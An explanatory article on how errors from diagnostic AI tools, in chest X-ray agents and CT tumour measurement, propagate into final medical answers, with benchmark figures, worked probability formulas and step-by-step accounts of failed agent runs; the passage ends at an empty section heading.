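# How errors in AI diagnostic tools reach the final medical answer, and how they can be caught

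## How a tool's mistake can reach the diagnosis

A diagnostic AI agent is a system in which a language model answers a medical question with the help of other programs, called tools. One tool might be a model that scores a chest X-ray for pneumonia, and another might search the patient's record. The language model (the reasoner) picks a tool, sends it a request, reads the result, and then either calls another tool or writes the answer. *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen et al., 2025) describes this as a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing that repeats until the system reaches its goal, hits a critical error or runs out of budget.

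Such systems combine a language model with specialised tools because language models measure badly and a specialised imaging model can do only one narrow task. Bluethgen and colleagues cite work by Ferber and colleagues in which tools raised a language model's accuracy from 30% to 87%. But medical tools are mostly AI models too, and Huai, Yang and Li (2026) point out in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* that they err and contradict each other. When a wrong tool output passes into a later step or into the final answer, engineers call it error propagation. Kantor (2026), writing for clinicians in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, contrasts a chatbot, whose mistake appears in the one answer the user reads, with an agent, whose answer may rest on dozens or thousands of intermediate steps that the user often never sees.

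It is unclear how much of this already affects patients. Bluethgen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agentic AI had not entered radiology practice, but in June 2026 Kantor described deployment in medicine as under way. Most of the evidence so far comes from benchmarks.

### One chest X-ray through the loop

*RadAgents* (2025) describes a chest X-ray agent from Oracle Health AI and Lehigh University and includes the trace of one run, which records the agent's tool calls, outputs and written reasoning. The agent is asked whether the trachea (windpipe) is in the middle of the chest, where it normally runs. A shift to one side can be a sign of fluid, a collapsed lung or a mass.

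A dispatcher language model classifies the question as one about airway anatomy and passes it to a second language model that handles airways. The second model calls a tool named "check_tracheal_position" with one argument, the organ. The tool outlines the trachea, computes the centre of the outline and applies a rule of thumb to it. It returns a status of "SUCCESS", an area of 12,490 pixels, the coordinates of the centre and the label "midline".

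The label is wrong. The outline itself was fine, but the rule of thumb misfired, probably because the patient stood slightly rotated.

A third language model now collects the results. It puts the same question to a separate model that answers free-form questions about images, and that model replies that the trachea appears deviated to the right. The conflict triggers a search for similar past X-rays. The search returns three, two of which show a rightward deviation, and the final answer is "deviated to the right".

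Without the cross-check, the same run ends in "midline" with a success status and no warning. This is a silent failure, a wrong output with no error message to distinguish it from a correct one. A crash is easier to handle because the agent can see the error and respond to it. The agent in *Meissa* (2026) recovered from 10 of 14 such visible errors.

The developers chose this trace to show the system working, but in their own tests it often failed to resolve conflicts. Tools or sub-agents disagreed in 38 of 100 test cases. The system resolved 26% of those conflicts when the model that reconciles the outputs had 4 billion parameters, 45% with 8 billion and 61% with 30 billion. When the system retrieved three X-rays per question, about 62% of them improved the answer and 14% made it worse. The correction also depends on a disagreement between models. If the second model had also returned "midline",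 the system would not have run a search.

### What the tools return, and how each goes wrong quietly

A classifier returns a label or a probability for a finding. The probability is calibrated if, among all films that score 0.8, about 80 in 100 have the finding. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether it is calibrated. Miscalibration matters more inside an agent than outside one because the score can determine whether other tools run. In the *RadAgents* procedure for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), a classifier scores the film first. Only films that reach a threshold go on to a model that draws a box around the suspected air, then to a lung outline that shows which side it is on, and then to a model that estimates its size. So if a film with a real pneumothorax scores 0.05, the later tools that might have contradicted that score never run.

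A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its accuracy. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) ran six vision-language models (models that take images and text together) on 856 chest X-rays and asked for a confidence figure with every answer. Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those responses contained an invented or missing finding or a similar error. This is an extreme case and can't be generalized to classifiers, which compute a probability rather than writing down a figure as a language model does. But *RadAgents* allows models of this type to be used as classifiers.

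A segmentation model returns a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to an organ or a lesion. Usually somebody wants a number from it. For heart size, the *RadAgents* procedure finds the row where the heart mask is widest, measures the heart and the chest on that row, and divides:

$$\text{cardiothoracic ratio} = \frac{\text{cardiac width}}{\text{thoracic width}}$$

On a standard chest X-ray taken from back to front, the heart counts as enlarged if its width is more than 0.5 times the width of the chest. Suppose the heart is really 148 pixels wide and the chest 300, which gives a normal ratio of 0.493. If the tool's outline of the heart extends five pixels into the fat beside it, the ratio rises to 0.51 and the label changes to "cardiomegaly". The outline still looks like a heart, the script that calculates the ratio accepts any two widths, and in routine use there is no reference outline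 to compare against.

A report generator can fail silently by inventing a finding and describing it in fluent radiological English. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) gives examples from a trained model that received no earlier images but still reported "Interval increase in bilateral pleural effusions" and a catheter in "Unchanged position". A reasoner that reads these reports receives a description of how the disease progressed that is not based on any observation.

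*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such mistakes occur. Three thoracic radiologists graded reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them. They recorded a hallucination in 0.3% to 17.4% of ratings for the five AI models, against 0.1% for reports by radiologists. The highest rate was for MAIRA-2, which is also one of the tools in *RadAgents*. The lowest was for AIRead, a commercial model, and two of the study's authors are affiliated with its maker. Clear language was no guide to accuracy. The graders rated the language of one model, Lingshu, as clear more often than that of radiologists (88% of ratings against 78%), but they also found an unacceptable, clinically significant miss more often (43% against 14%).

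Lim and colleagues defined hallucination narrowly, as information that a single frontal film can't supply. Wang and Li counted any finding absent from the reference labels and reported far higher rates. On normal films, the five models that write free text made this error in 43% to 89% of answers. However, one of the three prompts asked for a differential diagnosis, which invites speculation, and software did most of the scoring by matching keywords against labels that other software had extracted from the original reports. Newer versions have also replaced several of the models. The models probably do report findings that aren't there, but probably not at these exact rates.

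### Four places where the error can get in

The wrong diagnosis in the trachea example starts with a faulty tool, but a diagnosis can also go wrong when every tool works perfectly. It helps to distinguish four places where an error can start.

1. The tool is wrong. The false "midline" belongs here, and so does the heart outline that is five pixels too wide.

2. The agent calls the wrong tool, or passes the wrong arguments to the right one. In *RadAgents* the dispatcher activated the correct specialists in 87% of test cases with a small model and 93% with a larger one. Arguments are a subtler matter. *EATS* (2026) shows pairs of calls to the same diagnostic tool on the same case, with different prompts or a different choice of images, where the change of arguments altered how useful the output was. A side-view X-ray sent to a tool built for frontal views is a wrong argument too, and the tool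 may well return a normal-looking answer.

3. The agent misreads a correct output. Bluethgen and colleagues give the example of a CT tool that fails and an agent that reports "no nodules". They also sketch a slower version. A radiologist describes a "12 mm part-solid ground-glass nodule", which calls for another CT in 3 to 6 months. One agent shortens this to "12 mm ground-glass nodule", for which the interval is 6 to 12 months, and the next agent writes "12 mm pulmonary opacity", from which no clear recommendation follows. Each sentence is a fair summary of something. (Both examples are illustrations, with no measured frequency behind them.)

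4. The agent adopts a wrong output. It called a suitable tool and parsed the reply correctly, and the reply was false. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), which describes a chest X-ray agent that ties its conclusions to measurements from tools, concedes that the agent may propagate incorrect tool evidence and that nobody has established whether it can detect such errors.

A tool's error harms the diagnosis only if the agent adopts it, so engineers can either make the tool more accurate or make the agent reject more of its bad outputs. Neither change would help when the agent misreads the tool's output.

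The final answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, if any. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult real patient cases, all seven systems tested chose the correct option on one multiple-choice case, but three of them had misinterpreted the image. The systems therefore scored 100% on outcome and 57% on process.

### How many positive outputs are true

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 (it flags 90% of the films that show the disease) and a specificity of 0.90 (it clears 90% of the films that don't). If it reads one film from each of 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have the disease, it will flag about 45 of the 50 patients who have the disease and 95 of the 950 who don't. A positive output is therefore correct about 32% of the time (45 of 140), not 90%.

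Fifty patients are ill, and the tool flags 45 of them. The other 950 are well, and the tool flags 95 of those. That makes 140 positive outputs, 45 of them true, or about 32%. In general, with prevalence $p$:

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{\text{sens} \cdot p}{\text{sens} \cdot p + (1 - \text{spec})(1 - p)}$$

The negative outputs are excellent, by the way: 855 of 860 are correct.

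The same arithmetic applies to tools whose accuracy has been measured. In the study by Lim and colleagues, AIRead reported lung opacity in 200 of the 257 patients whose CT showed it and in 65 of the 221 whose CT didn't. About three quarters of its positive reports were therefore true, in an emergency department population where more than half the patients had an opacity. In a clinic where 5% of patients have one, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 12% of positive reports true. Sensitivity and specificity would also shift somewhat, since milder disease is harder to see. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, say more generally that a diagnostic tool's validity depends on prevalence, threshold and calibration in the population where doctors use it.

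A bare "positive" label doesn't include the disease's prevalence or the tool's error rates. Unless somebody supplies them, an agent gets the same word in the emergency department and in the screening clinic, even though the prevalence differs.

### When a tool makes the agent worse

An agent with a fallible tool can do better or worse than the same agent with no tool, and a small calculation gives the dividing line. Let $e$ be the tool's error rate, $A_0$ the agent's accuracy without the tool, $A_c$ its accuracy when the tool's output is correct, and $A_w$ its accuracy when the output is wrong. With the tool, the agent's overall accuracy is

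$$(1 - e)A_c + eA_w$$

This exceeds $A_0$ only if

$$e < \frac{A_c - A_0}{A_c - A_w}$$

Suppose correct tool outputs raise an agent's accuracy from $A_0 = 0.80$ without the tool to $A_c = 0.90$, and wrong outputs lower it to $A_w = 0.30$. A correct output gains ten percentage points and a wrong one loses fifty, so the agent needs five correct outputs to offset each wrong one. The tool therefore improves accuracy only if its error rate is below 0.10/0.60, or one in six. At an error rate of 10%, the agent's accuracy rises to 84%. At 20%, it falls to 78%, and the agent would do better without the tool.

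If the agent gets better at rejecting false outputs, so that $A_w$ rises to 0.60, it can tolerate one wrong output in three. If instead the reasoner gets better without the tool, so that $A_0$ rises to 0.88 and the other values stay the same, the limit falls to one in thirty. A tool that helped an older language model can therefore reduce the accuracy of a newer, better one.

In the prevalence example, a classifier with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 is wrong on 10% of all patients, which is below the formula's threshold of one in six. But it is wrong on 68% of the patients it flags as positive. If the same three accuracies held for those patients, the agent would be right about 49% of the time with the tool, compared with 80% without it. The average across all patients would hide this loss because the agent would do better on the many unflagged patients.

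The inequality is exact for one fixed set of cases, but we can't assume the other three numbers will stay the same when $e$ changes. A tool tends to fail on films that are also hard for the reasoner, and moving to a new hospital changes all four numbers at once. The inequality also counts every error equally, whether the tool misses a pneumothorax or reports one that isn't there. It is most useful as a reminder that knowing a tool is 85% accurate isn't enough to decide whether to use it.

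### Why two agreeing tools may share one mistake

The obvious defence is to ask a second tool. If each of two tools errs on 10% of films and their errors are independent, both err on 1% of films. Independence carries all the weight here. Write $\varphi$ for the correlation between the two tools' errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they fail on the same films. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \varphi e(1 - e)$$

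Wang and Li measured this correlation for every pair among their six models and found a mean of 0.46, with a range from 0.11 to 0.82. At 0.46 both tools err together on about 5% of films, five times the independent figure. Carry that into the clinic with 5% prevalence. One positive output was true 32% of the time. Two independent positive outputs would be true 81% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.46, among ill and healthy patients alike, the figure is only 47%. (The calculation borrows Wang and Li's number, which concerns any error in an answer, and applies it to one specific finding. It is an illustration.)

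Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, studied the same thing for segmentation. They took 11 public image encoders (the pretrained part of a model that turns an image into features), trained small outlining heads on top, and recorded which test images each one handled badly, with "badly" meaning roughly the lowest third of all scores. From the average failure correlation $\rho$ among $M$ models they computed an effective number of models:

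$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M - 1)\rho}$$

Pools of four different encoders counted as between 1.56 effective models (for polyps in the bowel) and 2.92 (for the optic disc at the back of the eye). The comparison on abdominal scans used three released systems, two versions of MRSegmentator and one of TotalSegmentator. Together they counted as 1.07 effective models on CT and 1.27 on MRI. MRSegmentator's developers had trained it partly on labels made with TotalSegmentator's help, and both systems belong to the same family of architectures.

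Models can make the same errors because they were trained on the same labels or built on the same pretrained core. Hard images can also cause shared errors, but Choi and colleagues found that models with a common core still failed together more than others after adjusting for difficulty. Further training does not reliably fix this. When the researchers fine-tuned the encoders on one eye task, the effective number of models in an average pool of four fell from 2.42 to 1.65 or 1.75, depending on the learning rate.

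Reasoners also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of benchmarks and 60% on another, at least about double the baseline. It also finds that more accurate models make more similar errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges that compare answers outside medicine had an average error correlation of 0.21. At that level, a unanimous verdict from all ten is worth about as much as agreement among 3.5 independent judges. All seven systems in *ClinEdge* missed the same second fracture on one hip film. That benchmark collects cases on which such systems fail, so it will overstate how common shared misses are, but its conclusion that asking a second vendor "is not really a second opinion" seems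 fair for cases of that kind.

Agreement between tools is still some evidence that a finding is correct. Wang and Li found that combining their six models cut invented findings by up to 85%, though the combination missed more real ones. A second tool helps most when it can fail only for different reasons than the first. In the trachea run, for example, a geometric rule failed on a rotated patient, but a model that used the whole image did not.

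Developers and hospitals have three main defences. Logging stores the trace of every run so that someone can later find where an error entered. Verification checks a tool's output before the system uses it. In *CXRAgent* (2025), for example, the central model compares each output with the image. In clinician review, a doctor approves or corrects the result. How well this works depends on how well the doctor resists automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

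## MedRAX: a chest X-ray agent and the ways it fails

In 2025 researchers in Toronto released MedRAX, an open-source agent that answers questions about chest X-rays. Other groups have since connected their own language models to its tools, so there are now published runs of both weak and strong models using the same tools, including some that went wrong.

### The tools and the loop

Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MedRAX*, use GPT-4o as the reasoner. GPT-4o is a general-purpose OpenAI model that reads images as well as text, so it can look at the film itself and doesn't depend on the tools for everything. In their experiments it could call six specialised models:

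| Tool | What the agent sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier (TorchXRayVision) | an image | probabilities for 18 findings |
| Segmentation model | an image and a list of organs | outlines of those organs |
| Phrase grounding (MAIRA-2) | an image and a phrase, such as "pleural effusion" | a box around the place that matches the phrase |
| Report generator | an image | a written report |
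| CheXagent | an image and a question | a free-text answer |
| LLaVA-Med | an image and a question | a free-text answer |

The agent runs the loop described earlier under a time limit, and it can stop to ask the user for more information. The program adds every tool output to a memory, which GPT-4o reads before its next step. The published algorithm does not check an output before adding it to the memory. The program also keeps tool outputs to avoid computing them twice, so a wrong output stays available for later questions about the same patient.

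In the paper's own example, the later steps depend on one classifier output. A user asks the agent to mark the main disease on a chest X-ray. The classifier returns 95% for effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). GPT-4o takes the higher figure, sends the phrase "pleural effusion" to the grounding tool, gets a box back and reports clear signs of effusion. The user then asks for an outline of the more affected lung, and the agent uses the box to choose the right lung. If the classifier had been wrong, the grounding tool would still have received "pleural effusion" and might well have returned a box.

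Fallahpour and colleagues don't print the system prompt, so readers can't see what instructions GPT-4o received about doubting tools. Their early impression, which they did not formally test, is that the agent did best when it used the tools without relying on them completely, and that prompts encouraging it to evaluate tool outputs critically may matter a good deal. They also concede that MedRAX sometimes has trouble with contradictory outputs, especially when the classifier and the segmentation model differ on a subtle pattern, and that it has no robust way to quantify uncertainty.

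### What the tools add to the score

To test the agent, the same team built ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 multiple-choice questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17%. They took 675 patient cases from Eurorad, a peer-reviewed collection of radiology case reports, and had GPT-4o write questions whose answers could be checked against the case text. They then removed questions that lacked necessary information or had answers the case text didn't support.

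MedRAX scored 63.1%, and GPT-4o without tools scored 56.4%. The gain was largest, about ten points, on questions that involve a diagnosis. On their own, CheXagent scored 39.5% and LLaVA-Med 28.7%, so GPT-4o improved with help from much weaker models. That can happen if the tools are right on different questions and GPT-4o discards enough of their mistakes. The multiple-choice format probably helps too, because a false finding that matches none of the six options is easy to discard, but the agent has no such list when a doctor asks for a free-text opinion.

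The tools didn't always help. On one part of CheXbench, an older set of chest X-ray questions, accuracy fell from 85.4% for GPT-4o alone to 82.9% for MedRAX. On another part, where guessing gives 50%, CheXagent alone scored 59.0% and MedRAX scored 52.6%. MedRAX can call CheXagent, so it evidently didn't always follow the better model.

Newer reasoners have changed the picture. *EATS* reran the agent with the same tools and three more recent models, and also tested a memory of past tool use (described below):

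| Reasoner | Without tools | In MedRAX | In MedRAX with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.4% | 63.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | not reported | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 63.1% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.4% | 83.1% | 85.7% |

GPT-5.5 without tools beats the original MedRAX by 19 points. The tools added 6.7 points to GPT-4o but only 0.7 to GPT-5.5, or about 18 questions out of 2,500. The standard error for a score of 83% on 2,500 questions is about 0.75 points, so the 0.7-point gain could be chance. The break-even formula in the previous section predicts this smaller gain, because the tools stayed the same while the reasoner's accuracy without them rose by 26 points.

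### A failed run, step by step

*Meissa*, from March 2026, connects a much smaller reasoner to the MedRAX tools. Its developers wanted a model that a hospital could run without sending data outside, so they trained one with 4 billion parameters on about 40,000 records of medical reasoning and tool use, generated largely with Google's Gemini-3-flash. It scores 62.8% on ChestAgentBench, almost the same as MedRAX with GPT-4o. The paper also describes several failed runs, but not how often such failures occur, and a larger reasoner may fail differently.

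One of them concerns a 70-year-old woman with a mechanical heart valve. On the front view, the lower two thirds of the left side of her chest are uniformly white. The side view shows a mass with a clear edge. The correct answer is a teratoma (a tumour that can contain several kinds of tissue) inside the lung, which needs surgery. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It calls CheXagent, which replies that there is no tension pneumothorax. This is an emergency in which air trapped around the lung builds up pressure inside the chest.

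2. It calls the grounding tool, which returns a location for "tension pneumothorax".

3. It calls the report generator, which describes pleural effusion and atelectasis.

4. It calls the classifier, which gives effusion a probability of 0.60 and atelectasis 0.53.

5. It concludes that the patient has a tension pneumothorax.

One tool had explicitly ruled this diagnosis out, and two others pointed to fluid and collapse. Only the box supported it, and the agent took the box as confirmation. But a grounding tool is asked where a finding is, which already assumes that the finding is there. In another run in *Meissa*, the same tool twice returned no coordinates, so the paper's claim that such tools return them for any phrase is too strong. Even so, a box means little until somebody has measured how often the tool draws one for a disease the patient doesn't have.

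The answer is also inconsistent with the film, because trapped air looks black on an X-ray and this area is white. But weighing the tools better would have only partly fixed the error, because none of the four outputs included a mass. An agent that relied on the report generator would have settled on effusion and atelectasis, which is less alarming but still wrong. To find the tumour, the reasoner had to read the image correctly itself.

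### Correct evidence ignored, and searches that don't end

The same agent can also fail by rejecting correct tool results. In one case, an 18-year-old has bronchiolitis obliterans, a disease that scars the small airways, but the X-ray looks normal. The agent has to choose the option that best describes the findings, and it makes six tool calls. CheXagent finds no thickening and, when called again, reports clear lungs. The grounding tool finds nothing in either of its two searches, the second of which is for fibrosis. The report generator describes clear lungs, and the classifier gives low probabilities throughout. The agent still writes that the side view shows a thickened, irregular bronchus and picks the wrong option.

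*Meissa* attributes this to the length of the accumulated text, which may make it harder for a small model to keep track of the evidence. Whatever the cause, telling the reasoner to be sceptical is not a simple fix, because more doubt about tools would have helped the woman with the teratoma but made things worse here.

The agent was also asked why the same film looks normal. It still kept calling tools to look for abnormalities until the software stopped it after 25 iterations, with no answer. Unlike the invented bronchus, this failure is at least obvious to the user.

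Crashes are also visible, and the agent handled them better. In a patient with a broken rib and a torn lung, CheXagent kept repeating the words "the patient", and the grounding tool stopped with a software error. The agent located the injury correctly using the report generator and its own reading of the side views. The 10 recoveries out of 14 mentioned earlier were of this kind, and the paper classes all 14 cases as recoverable. With so few cases, the true recovery rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 88%.

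On ChestAgentBench, this reasoner scored 54.2% when it never used tools and 45.9% when it always did. A hypothetical router that picked the better of the two approaches for every question would have scored 63.2%. Tools therefore corrected a wrong answer on 9.0% of questions (63.2 − 54.2) and made a right answer wrong on 17.3% (63.2 − 45.9), nearly twice as many. Misleading outputs explain only part of this loss, because the long contexts that tool calls produce also seem to hurt. When the model chose whether to call tools, it used them on 28% of questions and scored 62.8%, which is so close to the hypothetical router's score that the result needs replication.

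In a further test, the developers replaced the images that tools returned with random ones. On the questions where the agent used tools, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 51.4%, lower than the 54.2% it reached with tools switched off.

### Which tool to believe

If a general warning about tools isn't enough, the prompt could tell the reasoner which tools to trust. *Meissa* used such a prompt with Gemini-3-flash to generate training runs. For acute findings, the prompt ranks the report generator first, then the classifier if its probability exceeds 0.6, then the grounding tool, then CheXagent. LLaVA-Med comes last for several types of question, and the prompt forbids relying on it to tell left from right. The small model's prompt omits the rankings and contains only a general instruction to handle tool outputs critically. The model was supposed to learn the rest from the examples, but in the teratoma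 run it clearly hadn't.

The ranking also has a weakness. A high classifier score and a successful box together override a report that describes a clear film, but the box adds little protection if the tool that draws it tends to return one for whatever disease the classifier suggested.

In *EATS*, the agent tries to learn from experience instead. After each case, the reasoner scores every tool call it made from −1 to 1 on five criteria, such as whether the output was relevant, added information and agreed with the final answer. It does this without knowing the correct answer. For a new question, the agent retrieves up to three very similar past cases and checks how useful each tool was in them.

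With Qwen3-VL 32B and no memory, the average scores were 0.65 for the grounding tool, 0.44 for LLaVA-Med, 0.39 for the classifier, 0.32 for the segmentation model, 0.12 for the report generator and 0.07 for CheXagent. This is close to the reverse of the ranking for acute findings. Both rankings could be right, since the questions and the reasoners differ. But the scoring also seems likely to favour the grounding tool unfairly. When the tool draws a box for a disease the agent already suspects, the box is relevant, adds a location and agrees with the final answer, even if the disease isn't there.

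The developers checked for this kind of problem by giving the job to a judge that knew the correct answers. Accuracy with Qwen3-VL 32B went from 65.2% to 65.1%. This may mean that the reasoner judges its tools well without help, or that the exact scores don't matter much, since only a third of questions retrieved any past case and the memory added just 1.2 points for this model. The memory's 2.6-point gain for GPT-5.5 is more interesting because it is larger than the gain from the tools themselves.

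Memory can also change how the agent phrases its requests. In one case, a breathing tube was hard to insert, and the question was what had blocked its path. Without memory, the agent sent CheXagent a broad question about several conditions and got garbled text. With memory, it sent a specific question about dental prostheses and foreign bodies and got a usable answer.

### The right tools still leave many errors

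In all these runs the agent both chose the tools and interpreted their outputs, so it is hard to tell how much each step contributed to the errors. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, June 2026) partly separates the two. This benchmark has 107 tasks based on scans, pathology slides, reports and other medical images. Each task comes with a clinician-verified sequence of tool calls, usually about three, that leads to the answer. The agent has five tools, one each for reading text in an image, describing an image, describing a region of an image, searching Google and doing arithmetic.

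The researchers tested 18 models, and the best, GPT-5.4, scored 31.5 out of 100 when it had to choose its own tools. They then gave three models the correct sequence of tools, but the models still had to write the tools' arguments and the final answer. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 31.3 to 66.4, GPT-5.4's from 31.5 to 49.5, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 21.6 to 49.5.

Ashraf and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from poor control of the tools rather than poor clinical reasoning, but their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. The correct sequence removed 51% of the shortfall from a perfect score for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 36% for Qwen3.5-9B and 26% for GPT-5.4. The rest must come from faulty arguments, wrong tool outputs or poor use of correct outputs. Faulty arguments were especially common with the tool that describes a region, because the agent has to specify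 where to look. Across all models, agents correctly chose that tool only ten times, and four of those calls had faulty arguments, compared with about one in 118 calls to the tool that describes a whole image.

Many of the apparent errors in tool choice also had more basic causes. In 58% of failed runs, the first error was in the format of a request or the software connection, and in 99% of all runs the agent made fewer calls than the verified sequence contained. Better engineering of the agent might prevent many of these failures without changing the language model. The results also apply only loosely to MedRAX, because the benchmark has no disease classifier or segmentation model.

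GPT-5.4 scored highest with no tools, at 60.7. That was nearly twice its score when it chose its own tools, and 11 points above its score with the correct sequence.

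## Tumour measurement on CT: from outline to number to conclusion

Doctors often decide whether to continue a cancer treatment by checking whether the tumour has grown. An agent can do this check in three steps. A segmentation model outlines the tumour on each scan, a script calculates sizes from the outlines, and a rule converts the change in size into a category such as "stable disease" or "progression". The category doesn't show how close the change was to the cut-off, so the next step treats a patient just over the cut-off the same as one far beyond it.

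In 2025, Ferber and colleagues described in *Nature Cancer* an oncology agent that uses GPT-4 for reasoning. The segmentation model MedSAM outlines tumours on CT and MRI scans, and the agent uses a calculator to compare the outlined areas from different dates. Other models predict from microscope slides whether a tumour has mutations in the KRAS or BRAF genes, or microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that affects the choice of drug. The agent can also search guidelines, PubMed, Google and OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations.

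The team tested the agent on 20 realistic patient cases. The agent made 56 of the 64 tool calls the cases required (87.5%). Experts judged 91.0% of its statements correct, and 75.5% of its guideline citations were accurate. On the same cases, GPT-4 alone included 30% of the points experts expected in the answer and the agent included 87%, which is the rise mentioned earlier.

The study's tool failures were eight calls the agent should have made but didn't, and two attempts to use a tool without the data it needed. If MedSAM returns too wide an outline, the call still counts as a success, so the 87.5% success rate doesn't measure how often a wrong size reached the conclusion.

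### How a few millimetres become "progression"

For most solid tumours, clinical trials use a set of rules known as RECIST 1.1. A radiologist picks up to five tumours, measures a diameter of each and adds the diameters up. The disease has progressed if this sum is at least 20% and at least 5 mm larger than the smallest earlier sum. (A new tumour also counts as progression, whatever the sum.)

Suppose the true sum of tumour diameters was 50 mm in March and is 55 mm in June. The sum has grown by 5 mm but only 10%, so the patient has stable disease. If the tool instead measures 49 mm in March and 60 mm in June, the apparent growth is 11 mm, or 22%, and the category becomes progression. The March figure is off by 2% and the June figure by 9%. Neither error would look odd to someone checking the outlines one at a time, but together they might lead the oncologist to stop a drug that is working.

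How often this happens depends on the size of the tool's errors. Let $g$ be the true ratio of the later sum to the earlier one, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the relative error in each sum. If the errors on the two dates are independent and roughly normal, then for sums of this size

$$P(\text{progression}) \approx 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(1.2/g)}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the patient above, $g$ is 1.1. A tool with a typical error of 5% would report progression about 11% of the time, and a tool with a typical error of 10% about 27% of the time. With a 10% error, even a tumour that hasn't changed at all would count as progression about one time in ten.

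Comparing with the smallest earlier sum makes this worse, because the smallest of several measurements is more likely than the others to be an underestimate. If the true sum stays at 50 mm over four scans and the typical error is 5%, the smallest of the four readings will average about 47.4 mm. The threshold for progression is then about 57 mm instead of 60 mm.

Errors that stay the same from scan to scan do much less harm. A tool that makes every diameter 10% too long turns 50 and 55 mm into 55 and 60.5 mm, and the growth is still 10%. So for this rule a slightly biased tool can be safer than an unbiased but erratic one, as long as nobody changes the software between scans. A constant error can still change the result when a rule compares one measurement with a fixed cut-off. It can also distort a ratio within one image, such as the cup-to-disc ratio in glaucoma screening, if the tool gets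 only one of the two parts wrong.

The percentage error or change in a tumour's size also depends on whether size is measured as diameter, area or volume. A sphere's volume grows with the cube of its diameter, so a 10% overestimate of the diameter becomes a 33% overestimate of the volume ($1.1^3 = 1.331$). For a tumour 20 mm across, an outline drawn 1 mm too far out all the way round is enough to cause this. Similarly, 20% growth in diameter means 44% growth in area and 73% in volume. If an agent applies the 20% rule for diameters to areas, it will mistake a 25% rise in area for progression, even though the outline and arithmetic are correct and the diameter has grown by only about 12%.

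### Exact measurements, wrong answers

*DeepTumorVQA* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of the trouble comes from the measurements by giving an agent perfect ones and asking it multiple-choice questions about abdominal CT scans. The full collection has 476,000 questions on 9,262 scans, and the test uses 10,000 of those questions. Radiologists outlined the organs and tumours, and software computed the correct answers from those outlines.

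The questions fall into four stages. Recognition means deciding whether something is there, such as a tumour in the liver. Measurement means finding a number, such as the tumour's volume. Visual reasoning means combining findings, for example to decide which kidney is larger. Medical reasoning means applying a clinical rule, such as tumour staging. One patient in the collection has a pancreatic tumour 2.1 cm across, which makes it stage T2. Tumours of up to 2 cm are T1, so a measurement 1 mm shorter would change the stage.

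The agent can call a tool that outlines an organ or tumour, a tool that measures it, a small library of clinical criteria and a tool that crops the image. In the main experiment the outlining and measuring tools return values from the radiologists' outlines. The tools are therefore right by construction, and any wrong answer must come from the agent. The researchers also added random errors of about 10% to the measurements, and in a further test gave the model the correct numbers as text, without tools or an image. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters:

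| Stage | Image only | Exact tools | Tools with 10% error | Exact numbers as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 58.4% | 50.1% | 45.9% | 68.8% |
| Measurement | 29.3% | 64.8% | 39.6% | 63.3% |
| Visual reasoning | 38.4% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 40.6% |
| Medical reasoning | 27.4% | 52.3% | 45.5% | 59.1% |
| All questions | 38.5% | 48.5% | 38.3% | 54.4% |

Guessing would give 50% on recognition and 25% on measurement, and without tools the model barely beats chance on measurement. A senior radiologist who estimated sizes by eye also struggled, getting 40% of the measurement questions right in a sample of 200 questions. Exact tools help the model a great deal, but it still gets more than a third of the measurement questions wrong, even though a tool can supply the number or the values needed to calculate it. The model's overall score is about six points higher when it gets the numbers as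 plain text than when it has to call tools for them.

A 10% error in the measurements removes the entire benefit of the tools (38.3% accuracy, against 38.5% with the image alone). The test with added errors covered only 845 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a loss of ten points is too large to be chance. Errors of 25% reduced measurement accuracy to 27.5%, which is close to guessing. A 10% error in a tumour's diameter produces an even larger error in its volume, 33%. The pixels in these scans are 0.5 to 1 mm wide, so the diameter of a 20 mm tumour is 10% too large if the outline is one or two pixels too far out on each side.

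The fall is probably steeper than it would be in a clinic, because the wrong options can lie within a few per cent of the right one. Chen and colleagues give this explanation in one place but report elsewhere that the spacing of the options doesn't explain the effect. The fall was smaller for questions with broad categories. In their example, a spleen of 621 cm³ counts as moderately enlarged, and they say it would take an error of more than 28% to change its grade. That is true only of overestimates, because the next grade up begins at 800 cm³. The lower boundary is 500 cm³, so an underestimate of 20% is enough.

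The researchers also replaced the radiologists' outlines with automatic ones from TotalSegmentator. Qwen3.5-9B then lost about half of the ten points it had gained from tools, while a smaller model trained on this kind of task lost only 2.9 points. The smaller model's result is encouraging for organs, which TotalSegmentator outlines well. But Chen and colleagues caution that a fallback in the software may partly explain the results on tumour questions, so we can't conclude much about automatic tumour outlines from the small loss.

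### What the agent did with the numbers

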